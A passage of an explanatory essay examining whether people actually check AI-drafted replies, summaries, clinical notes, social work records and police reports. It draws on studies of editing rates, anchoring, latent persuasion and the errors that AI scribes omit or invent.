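Many of the changes they did make had nothing to do with accuracy. Across the two editing methods, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions of missing or local information, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and nine changes of wording or structure. The corrections could be important. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon changed it to say that they use needles for some steps. Another surgeon objected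 to advice to fast for six hours before an operation that usually needs only local anaesthetic and a two-hour fast.

The times suggest that the surgeons usually looked at the drafts they accepted. When editing directly, they spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each question overall and 50.2 seconds on those where they changed the draft, which implies about 21 seconds on those where they didn't. The answers were roughly 60 words long, so this was typically enough time to read the question and the draft once, though probably not to look anything up. Because these times are averages, the surgeons may still have sent some drafts unread.

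The surgeons accepted most of the drafts, yet other surgeons rated the answers that began as AI drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than those written from scratch. The raters did not know how each answer had been produced. They rated 14 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven that surgeons had edited directly and five that they had edited through instructions.

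The surgeons' own answers were often very short. One told a patient that complete rest was not necessary and that they could resume their daily activities, but mentioned no precautions. Raters considered this answer inaccurate and potentially harmful. An AI draft with a few uncorrected flaws may still be better than what a busy doctor would have written, at least for common questions about a standard operation. This is less reassuring for unusual messages, because a generic answer to them is more likely to be wrong.

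### Careful checking uses up the time saved

Hospitals introduce AI drafts partly to save time, but clinicians have to spend some of that time checking them. In San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had not joined the pilot. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before replying by 21.8%. The time they then took to reply fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and their replies became 17.9% longer.

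In the group that received drafts immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Five extra seconds are too few to read a 100-word draft properly. But not every message came with a draft, and physicians could keep reading after they clicked "Start with Draft", so the figures are consistent with either a quick skim or a closer reading that continued during editing.

Groningen's logs also show physicians spending more time reading and less time writing when they used a draft. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft took 53 seconds to begin their reply and another 74 to finish it, while those who started with a blank page took 34 and 88. In total, the typical reply took 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

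In the New York study, the median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The study did not assign drafts at random, and staff may have used them for easier messages that they would have answered faster anyway.

Unused drafts can take up time too. The New York researchers could not tell for certain whether staff had read the drafts they ignored, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports their estimate that reading a draft increased reading time by 135% compared with reading the patient's message alone. A clinician who reads every draft and rejects four out of five may well lose time overall. It would be quicker to learn which kinds of message the AI handles badly and skip those drafts.

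How much time a draft can save also depends on the user's job. In the study of 323 staff, support workers saved 23 seconds per message with a draft, while clinicians saved only three. Clinicians still used drafts more often than scheduling staff (43% compared with 33%), so speed is evidently not the only reason people use them. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff felt less burdened and exhausted after five weeks even though they spent as much time on messages as before.

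The Indian eye surgeons had the clearest time saving, almost all of it from drafts they sent unchanged. They took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 50 seconds to edit a draft. A hospital that judges the tool by minutes saved is therefore likely to get the best results from doctors who edit least.

A team from Dartmouth College compared AI-generated replies with real responses, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply themselves. The team's paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), uses the amount of editing to measure how far a draft is from what a clinician would send. A new method of producing drafts reduced that editing by 26%,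 according to Patient Care Online (2026).

Better models may reduce the work further. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Replies from two hospital-managed systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought these replies would need much less editing.

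Most of the live studies observed clinicians using older models, so the low rates of use they found may not last. If the obvious faults disappear, clinicians will have fewer reasons to discard a draft, and more of them may send one after a quick look. The total number of errors could still fall. But clinicians now avoid some subtle omissions by chance, because they discard the draft for its wrong tone, and they would lose that protection if the tone were right.

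The 2026 studies do not show whether clinicians would catch the remaining errors. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, and the Dartmouth comparison concerns how much a draft would need to change. A direct test would count how many known errors in drafts remained in the replies clinicians sent from a working inbox. None of the live studies described here did this. They measured use, editing, time or opinions, and the experiment that measured how many errors were caught took place outside normal work.

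### Suggestions in customer service

Customer service agents do more repetitive work than doctors, and their mistakes are usually less dangerous. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a business software company in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). While an agent chatted with a customer, an AI tool suggested replies that only the agent could see. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or write something else.

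On average, agents followed about 38% of the suggestions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Access to the tool increased the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

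The tool was trained on past conversations, with extra weight on those of the best agents, so a newcomer could pick up a good explanation that an expert already knew. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely improved more, and some of the improvement persisted when the tool was temporarily unavailable. This is indirect evidence that agents read the suggestions well enough to learn from them.

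The study is weaker evidence about oversight. An agent who follows 38% of suggestions may be choosing carefully or may be too busy typing to look at the rest. The study measured speed, successful resolutions and customer satisfaction, but not how many wrong suggestions agents rejected. Newcomers benefited most from the tool, but they were also less equipped than experienced agents to recognise a wrong answer about the product.

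### What a tap can show

Even less is known about whether people read the short replies they send with one tap. The figures Kannan and colleagues published on Smart Reply don't show whether users had read the email they were answering or how often the reply was wrong.

More detailed logs could give some evidence of whether people read before replying. Somebody who replies two seconds after opening a 300-word email can't have read it all, unless they had already seen it in a notification or on another device. A longer delay would prove less, because the person may have been reading the email or doing something else.

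## How a suggestion changes the judgement of the person reviewing it

Reading times can reveal that someone sent a draft unread, but not that a draft shifted the judgement of someone who read it carefully. Suppose a customer service employee would have offered an unhappy customer a $40 refund, but first sees an AI draft that offers $100. The employee finds this too generous, lowers it to $80 and sends the message. In the log, the employee appears to have read the draft carefully and made a sizeable correction, but the customer gets twice what the employee would have offered without the draft.

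Extra time may help a reviewer who hasn't looked at the case properly. It helps less if the suggestion has changed the reviewer's idea of a reasonable refund, because a second reading will probably lead to the same answer.

### Anchoring, automation bias and persuasion

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's judgements to stay too close to the first figure or opinion they come across. The employee moves away from $100, but not as far as $40. A colleague's guess could have had the same effect as a machine's suggestion.

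An employee shows automation bias by approving an AI-drafted reply that offers a $100 refund when the company's policy, open in another window, limits refunds to $50. In ordinary persuasion, a message meant to convince gives reasons that the reader can weigh. For example, the draft might point out that the company missed two delivery dates, and the employee might check the dates and decide that $100 is fair. These effects can happen at once, and most experiments on writing suggestions measure how much people's judgements changed without establishing which effect was responsible.

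### Suggested replies and the tone of messages

Robertson and colleagues found that Outlook users tended to choose short, positive and polite suggested replies. Researchers can't tell from click records alone whether those users already wanted to sound cheerful or did so because of the replies Outlook offered. To find out, they have to give similar people different suggestions.

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues asked 291 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. Some pairs saw Google's suggested replies, some saw only positive or only negative ones, and some saw none. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive ones. Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than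 those with none.

When the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences almost vanished. Just seeing the suggestions had not noticeably changed the tone of what people wrote themselves. But in a separate experiment with 219 pairs, people whose partner used more suggested replies wrote more positively in their own words, because they were responding to friendly messages without knowing which ones AI had written.

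Wenker (2023) argues in *Who Wrote this?* that suggested replies cause a "loss of agency", meaning that some of the user's power to decide passes to the software without the user's control. Proposed mechanisms include time pressure, complacency and *priming*, in which a word or idea makes a related response come to mind more readily without the person noticing.

To test the theory, Wenker asked 346 employees of two German companies to answer 12 emails. One group saw replies written by colleagues, another saw AI suggestions, and a third saw the AI suggestions under a time limit of a few seconds per email. Everyone could also write their own reply. Software scored the tone of each reply from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

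| Group | Average tone of suggestions | Average tone of answers | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written suggestions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92.1% |
| AI suggestions | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87.4% |
| AI suggestions with a time limit | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83.0% |

Wenker reads the more positive answers in the AI groups as evidence of priming, but a simpler explanation is that most of the answers were themselves suggestions. More cheerful suggestions would produce more cheerful answers even if nobody's judgement changed. Tone is also only an indirect measure of agency. People often answered a note of thanks with "You're welcome!", and many would presumably have written the same thing without a suggestion.

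The time limit made answers more positive, as the theory predicts, but it also made people accept fewer suggestions. For an email that asked two questions, acceptance fell from about 70% to 54%. Wenker concluded that some employees had resisted the loss of agency by typing an answer when they were in a hurry and no suggestion fitted. The experiment could not test complacency because the companies' works councils objected to questions that might reflect on individual performance. Some employees brought it up anyway, and one saw it as an advantage that "you don't have to read the emails quite so carefully".

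People also reject replies that plainly don't fit. In *Do we really want AI answering on our behalf?*, Falip and Gauducheau (2024) gave 56 French students 18 messages with suggested replies on paper. The students used a suggestion alone for 36% of their answers, their own words for another 36%, and a mixture for the rest. One message came from a colleague disappointed that the student had missed a meeting. None of the 138 replies collected from Google's software contained an apology, and 51 of the 56 students wrote their own answer.

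### Writing suggestions and people's opinions

People can easily notice that a suggested reply lacks an apology because they already know they owe one. Suggestions may have more influence when people are still making up their minds.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote alone.

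In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

People who finished quickly followed the assistant's side more closely, so haste explains part of the effect on the posts. But the effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

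Jakesch and colleagues use the term *latent persuasion* for the influence a model has, even if nobody intends it, when it offers some opinions more often than others and so makes them easier to express. They doubt that good arguments explain all of the effect, because participants leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually.

To see how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed 1,291 of the original sessions and ran new ones with 19 people, who then watched a replay of their writing and described what they had been thinking. The suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what to say. People then asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, rather than what they thought.

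A suggestion is easier to accept when people ask only whether it is wrong, rather than whether it says what they meant to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". An Indian eye surgeon in Sharma's study had left a draft unchanged for almost the same reason. Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence, since some people then argued against a point they might not otherwise have raised.

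Most participants felt in control because they could change or refuse any sentence, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant suggested. Two participants eventually stopped reading suggestions to the end before accepting them because they had agreed with the earlier ones.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, and people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

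Warnings did not solve the problem. The researchers tried a disclaimer like the ones chatbots carry about possible mistakes. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, they also told people before or after the task that the AI was biased, but Naaman said that "nothing helped". People can't tell from a general warning how far their opinion has moved, so it gives them little help in correcting it.

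Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, while Hohenstein and colleagues found that suggestions mattered only when people used them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first study measured opinions and the second measured the emotional tone of messages. An argument about the death penalty can bring a consideration to mind that stays there after the reader rejects the suggested sentence, but reading "I'm afraid not" needn't make anyone gloomier.

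An experiment on hiring is closer to a reviewer's work because it involves judging somebody else. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 people to assess two applicants for a job as a financial analyst, Jennifer and John. The writing assistant suggested neutral descriptions of John. Its suggestions for Jennifer were either neutral, stereotypically female (such as "supportive") or stereotypically male (such as "analytical"). People who saw the stereotypically male words rated Jennifer as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary, but they were also less willing to work with her.

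### When the summary comes before its source

Readers usually see an AI summary before the material it covers, as in Gmail. Amazon shoppers can also read an AI overview of customer reviews before the reviews themselves. In *First Impressions*, published in September 2026, Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested experimentally whether this order matters.

In one study, 278 people rated four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description and rated each product on a five-point scale, as if buying it for a friend. Half then saw an AI summary, rated the product again, read four customer reviews and gave a final rating. The other half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers had edited Amazon's real summaries to make positive and negative versions that covered the same features, so the summary sometimes agreed with the reviews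 and sometimes contradicted them.

An AI summary shifted people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they saw it after them. The reviews had roughly the same influence whether they came first or second. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. This may be partly because a seller's description already makes a product sound good, which leaves a positive summary less room to improve people's attitude.

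Wang and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring, but it also shows that people can overcome an anchor. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. The researchers measured the change immediately after each source, so the large early shift shows that summaries make a strong first impression, but not that the impression lasts once people read the reviews. The risk is greater for readers who stop at the summary, as busy people often will. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary use, since real summaries are usually more measured than the edited ones.

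Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but in about 28% it had moved their rating more than the reviews had. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI," but distrusting the summary did not always stop it from affecting participants.

### Can an influenced reviewer still be an independent check?

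A second opinion is most useful when the second person makes different mistakes from the first. If the AI's answer shapes the reviewer's view, the reviewer will tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, and their approval will add little. On this argument, someone who has seen the AI's answer before forming a view can't check it independently.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that suggests how large this effect could be. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

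Suppose an AI and a human reviewer each get 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong in about 10 cases and disagree in about 180. The table compares a reviewer who always keeps their own answer with one who switches to the AI's answer in a third of disagreements, equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Keeps own answer | Gives way in a third of disagreements |
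|---|---:|---:|
| AI errors that get through | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer's errors where the AI was right | 90 | 60 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |

The second reviewer's catch rate for the AI's mistakes has fallen from 90% to 60%, so they let through 30 more of them. They are just as accurate overall because the AI also helps them avoid 30 mistakes of their own.

Advice is supposed to change minds, so a reviewer who is influenced by the AI isn't necessarily showing bad judgement. A doctor who never reconsidered after hearing a colleague's opinion would be a worse doctor. If the AI in the example made only 20 mistakes, giving way in a third of disagreements would reduce the reviewer's total errors from 100 to about 73. But the reviewer would still catch only 60% of the AI's errors, so an organisation that wants a check on the AI can't assume it has one just because the combined decisions have improved.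 A good reviewer gives way more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, which requires some knowledge that the AI's answer hasn't supplied.

The argument that these effects are too small to matter is fairly convincing for one-tap replies, given that Google's suggestions did not measurably brighten conversations. The studies of opinions also used assistants designed to take sides, so a typical email tool probably has less effect. But *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones, and drafting tools now write whole messages. A small shift can also change the outcome of a borderline case, such as a post that only just breaks a rule. If thousands of reviewers use the same model, their small shifts may all be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

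People may also approve of the result on reflection. One of Bhat's participants watched the replay, saw that the text had moved away from a neutral position and "was fine with it". Another was glad to be given topics they hadn't thought of. Someone who had underrated Jennifer might likewise be grateful for a push towards a fairer assessment. If a writer considers an argument and adopts it, there is little reason to say the opinion isn't now their own.

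But the participant who was fine with the change did not know that the researchers had told the assistant to take a side, which they revealed only after the interview. Approval would mean more from someone who knew which side the suggestions favoured and had seen what they left out. Even then, it would show only whether the writer accepts the text as their own. When a doctor signs an AI summary, the patient needs the summary to be accurate, however comfortable the doctor is with it.

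## Checking a summary against its source

To find out whether a summary is accurate, somebody has to compare it with its source, and omissions make this especially difficult.

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a knee that has hurt for three weeks. Ibuprofen helps, but she mentions that her stools have been black for a few days. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, which ibuprofen can cause. The doctor tells her to stop taking it, orders a blood test to look for signs of bleeding, and explains that the knee pain is probably arthritis. The doctor doesn't examine the knee. An AI scribe then drafts this note:

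> Three weeks of knee pain due to arthritis, relieved by ibuprofen. No swelling on examination. Blood test ordered.

| Mistake in the note | What the doctor must do to find it |
|---|---|
| An examination that never took place | Read the sentence and remember that there was no examination |
| "Due to arthritis", when the doctor thought arthritis was only probable | Notice that a word of doubt has gone |
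| No mention of the black stools or the advice to stop ibuprofen | Remember both without a prompt, or go back through the recording |

Nothing in the note shows that the black stools were left out, and the blood test looks routine for a sore knee. A colleague who relied on the note a month later might well prescribe more ibuprofen.

### Why a full check costs so much

A reader can check an invented sentence by looking it up in the source. If an AI-generated consultation note invents a mention of swelling and the software keeps a transcript, the doctor can search it for "swelling", find nothing and delete the sentence. An omission gives the doctor no term to search for, so ruling out omissions requires going through the whole consultation. The time this takes depends on the length of the source, however short the summary is. At about 150 spoken words a minute, a ten-minute consultation produces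 1,500 words, which take roughly six minutes to read, compared with a few seconds for the note.

Checking a summary of an email thread against the full thread takes longer than reading the thread without a summary. If the thread takes eight minutes to read and the summary takes one, trusting the summary saves seven minutes, but checking it in full takes nine minutes in total. Looking up only the names, dates and prices is quicker, but it misses most of what the summary leaves out. Reading the summary first can also influence how the reader interprets the thread.

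A doctor checking an AI-drafted note has two advantages over somebody reading an email summary. The doctor would otherwise have to write the note, so even a slow check may still save time. The doctor was also at the appointment and can compare the draft with memory with almost no effort. But memory is unreliable for passing remarks, particularly after the doctor has seen a dozen more patients. Social workers and police officers who sign AI-drafted records are in much the same position.

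### Errors in drafted clinical notes

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' ratings of 356 of these drafts. The physicians looked for omissions, invented content, bias and *accidental inclusions*, meaning real information from the conversation that the software got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. They scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it).

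| Type of error | Drafts affected | Errors with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems, and most of the errors were mild or moderate. In one draft, for example, the software listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error with a severity of 4 or 5. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and a third draft did not mention a CT scan that the physician had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, around 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious.

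Omissions were the most common error, but invented content was about twice as likely to be serious (22% of cases compared with 11%). Omissions may outnumber inventions by more than the physicians reported. To identify omissions, the physicians asked themselves, typically about four hours after the visit, what they would have included if they had written the note without AI. They were unlikely to report a remark that they had forgotten too. But some of the omissions they did report may have been things they saw or thought but never said aloud, which a recording can't capture.

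Checking was also unpopular in the pilot. The physicians had all volunteered and agreed to rate drafts. Taylor and colleagues asked each of them to rate 20 and sent regular reminders. Entering the ratings took a median of 38 seconds per draft, but the typical physician rated only 11 drafts.

Physicians presumably corrected the errors they reported. The other 7,189 drafts are more worrying because nobody had asked the physicians to look for particular kinds of error in them. The software company supplied editing figures for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them (14.9%) unchanged. They may have checked these notes and found nothing to fix, since most of the rated drafts needed no correction. But some physicians changed an average of 2% of the words and others 69%, and differences between patients are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for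 changes in the share of unedited notes, which could be an early sign that physicians are becoming less careful.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so an AI draft could be an improvement even if some of its errors go uncorrected. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI notes with physicians' notes using recordings of 97 visits. The physicians had not been at the visits and wrote their notes from the recordings. Other clinicians then rated both sets without knowing which was which. Some of the researchers worked for Suki, the company that makes the AI scribe they tested.

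The raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The AI notes were wordier but scored 4.22 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 3.80 for the doctors' notes. The raters preferred the AI note in 47% of cases and the doctor's in 39%. These results suggest that an AI draft may well omit less than a note a doctor writes from scratch. But a doctor who leaves something out has often decided that it doesn't matter, while nobody has judged whether an omission in an AI draft matters until a doctor notices it.

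The share of AI notes in which reviewers found invented content was almost three times as high in Palm's study as in the Davis study. One likely reason is that Palm's raters could consult the recording and transcript, while the Davis physicians relied mainly on memory. The comparison proves little, because the studies also used different raters and may have used different software.

### What clinicians change, and why

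Clinicians at another Californian health system, in Irvine, often made substantial changes to AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of notes from 200 encounters, written by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Software marked every word the clinicians had inserted, deleted or replaced, and eight researchers sorted the 713 edited passages by subject.

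Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. A passage could fall into several categories. Changes to terminology (12%) and to tone or certainty (7%) were much less common. One clinician changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. A hand surgeon replaced a general description with measurements for particular fingers. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", turned a patient's chatty account into medical language, or broke a long paragraph into a list.

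These clinicians had evidently read at least part of their drafts closely. But the researchers deliberately chose notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show how many notes clinicians accepted without reading. Without recordings, the researchers also couldn't count the remaining errors or tell whether a symptom the clinician inserted was one the patient had mentioned and the software had missed. Insertions made up 31 per cent of the individual word changes, but that figure doesn't measure how many omissions the clinicians missed.

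*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines why clinicians make these changes, using interviews with 30 people from the same health system who used a scribe made by Abridge. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned adding the detail their specialty needs (25), meeting billing and legal standards or matching the stated certainty to the evidence (25), and making notes shorter or more professional (26).

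The clinicians described several ways an accurate recording can still produce a misleading note. The software often left out *pertinent negatives*, the symptoms or past illnesses that a patient says they have not had. Without them, a reader can't tell from the note whether the patient said "no" to chest pain or the doctor never asked, and that answer may be what ruled out a heart problem. If the patient's first account of what happened was later corrected, the draft might still keep it unless somebody explicitly repeated the new version.

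Other mistakes came from conversations among more than two people. One draft recorded a spouse's history of organ transplantation as the patient's. Another included a discussion of somebody else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come in to talk about. Drafts also left out clinicians' doubts. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," one clinician complained.

Clinicians made some edits mainly to satisfy insurers or protect themselves legally, rather than to correct errors. An oncology clinician added details of a consent discussion because insurers required them. A neurosurgeon made sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, since the insurer might otherwise refuse to pay for an operation. One specialist wrote "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed.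 Such pressures give clinicians a strong reason to look for missing details that affect payment or liability, but less reason to look for a missing remark about black stools.

Many clinicians had also changed the way they speak during visits. If a patient pointed at a rash on their right arm, for example, the clinician would say aloud where it was. Some described an examination as they carried it out, or summarised the plan at the end of the visit. This can prevent omissions that the doctor would otherwise have to find later, and a spoken summary gives the patient a chance to object. However, Guo and colleagues warn that patients may be confused if a doctor starts using medical jargon for the software.

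### Social work records

Social workers have much to gain from AI-drafted records. They spend only about 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), a study of AI transcription in social work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The tools it covers record a meeting and can turn the transcript into a summary or an official document. In 2025, 85 local authorities used one such tool.

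The institute conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers but also with senior managers and people who develop or evaluate the tools. Its research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. It ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with adult social care. Interviewees were generally enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could finish work on time for the first time in years.

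Social workers disagreed about how to check the results. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the range in a webinar hosted by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. At one extreme, social workers went through each document line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. A one-hour visit produces perhaps 9,000 words of speech, and most people can read about 500 in two minutes. The quicker group had time to read a short record but not to compare it with the transcript.

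The most alarming error anyone described was a false report that a client had suicidal thoughts. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the social worker as saying the client had "at no point" talked about suicide. The worker removed the claim before it entered the official record. Other mistakes did enter official records. One social worker had seen a child's file with wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat.

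Irrelevant details can also hide an omission. Bruff gave the example of a document about the weather or somebody's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments at home. The record looks full, so a reader in a hurry may not realise that the important point is missing.

Parker points out that slight but persistent gender bias is harder to spot than a false statement. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics had language models summarise real care notes twice, changing only the person's gender. Google's Gemma model tended to emphasise a man's health problems more than those of a woman with otherwise identical notes. In one pair, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this pattern. A social worker who saw only the woman's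 summary would have no reason to object, because each sentence could be defended. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares summaries of many people, which an individual reviewer has no opportunity to do.

None of the interviewees reported errors remaining in their own records, though some had seen them in colleagues' work. This is weak evidence of how well they were checking, since people who miss an error usually don't know it. Councils can't easily tell either. Bruff said that most of their evaluations focused on time savings, partly because councils had bought the tools to cope with a shortage of resources. One manager hoped that social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one.

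The social workers were responsible for finding errors. They accepted this as part of their professional duty, but the institute warned that they could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes the software made. Parker argues that employers should protect the time saved so that workers can use some of it for reviewing. Otherwise, a council can count the hours saved by quick checks as an efficiency while the individual worker is blamed for errors they miss.

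Some councils do more. In the same webinar, a social work leader from Dumfries and Galloway said that the council had trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom used the tool regularly. It had also added quality checks by managers, who make sure that records are personal to each child and don't look as though AI wrote them. Managers who weren't at the meeting can recognise generic wording, but they can't tell from memory what the record leaves out. Removing signs of AI may also make later readers less alert to possible errors. Bruff, by contrast, wanted AI use to be easier to identify for the people who make decisions from these records.

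In November 2026 the British government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care in England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes it as non-statutory and aimed mainly at local authorities. Isabelle Trowler, the department's chief social worker, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This partly answers the complaint that social workers had been left to manage the risks alone.

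The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) measures success mainly by speed. It cites a pilot in Swindon in which the average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to 90 minutes. It gives no figures for errors or for how much of the 90 minutes staff spent checking.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

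A police report can influence whether prosecutors charge someone, and the officer may have to defend it in court months later. In 2024 Axon, a leading American supplier of police body cameras, introduced Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative for the report. The model works only from the audio, so the report will omit a silent gesture or a knife on a table unless someone mentioned it or the officer adds it.

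The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes police use of AI to draft reports, discussed the safeguards in one such program, Draft One, in a December 2024 white paper. Draft One leaves placeholders where it needs more information, and the officer has to fill them in or delete them. The officer must also sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that it is accurate. A department can set the program to insert obvious mistakes, which the officer has to find and remove. It can also restrict the program to less serious incidents.

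Of these safeguards, only the placeholders deal directly with omissions. A placeholder such as "[describe the suspect's clothing]" would show the officer that something is missing. But the software can mark only the gaps it detects, and it can't detect that an officer saw a knife nobody talked about. The planted mistakes can reveal that an officer hasn't read the draft, but an officer could remove an absurd sentence without comparing the rest of the report with the video or their own memory. The signature makes the officer responsible for the report, however long they spent on the draft.

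The ACLU's more fundamental objection is that reading an AI narrative based on the camera recording before writing anything down may alter what an officer remembers. The officer's recollection and the recording are separate pieces of evidence, and a court can learn from the differences between them. Writing down a few key facts before reading the narrative would reduce this risk, but it would also take up some of the time that the program is supposed to save.

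AI drafting may save little time. In a 2024 study, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that AI drafting from body-camera audio did not make officers faster at writing reports.

Some errors are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing AI report-writing software, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog because the camera had picked up the sound of *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Background audio could also lead the software to attribute a line from a television crime drama to a suspect, and an officer might not notice that error as quickly.

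In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the AI's original draft once an officer had copied the text into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody could later establish which sentences the AI had written and which the officer had added or changed. If a false statement came up in court, an officer could blame the software, and the defence would have no draft to check that claim against.

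Axon replied that Draft One follows normal police practice, in which departments save the final report but not the edits. The company said that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. The system also logs each use of Draft One, and reports carry a disclaimer by default. Axon had recently added a way for departments to see how many drafts each officer had generated and submitted.

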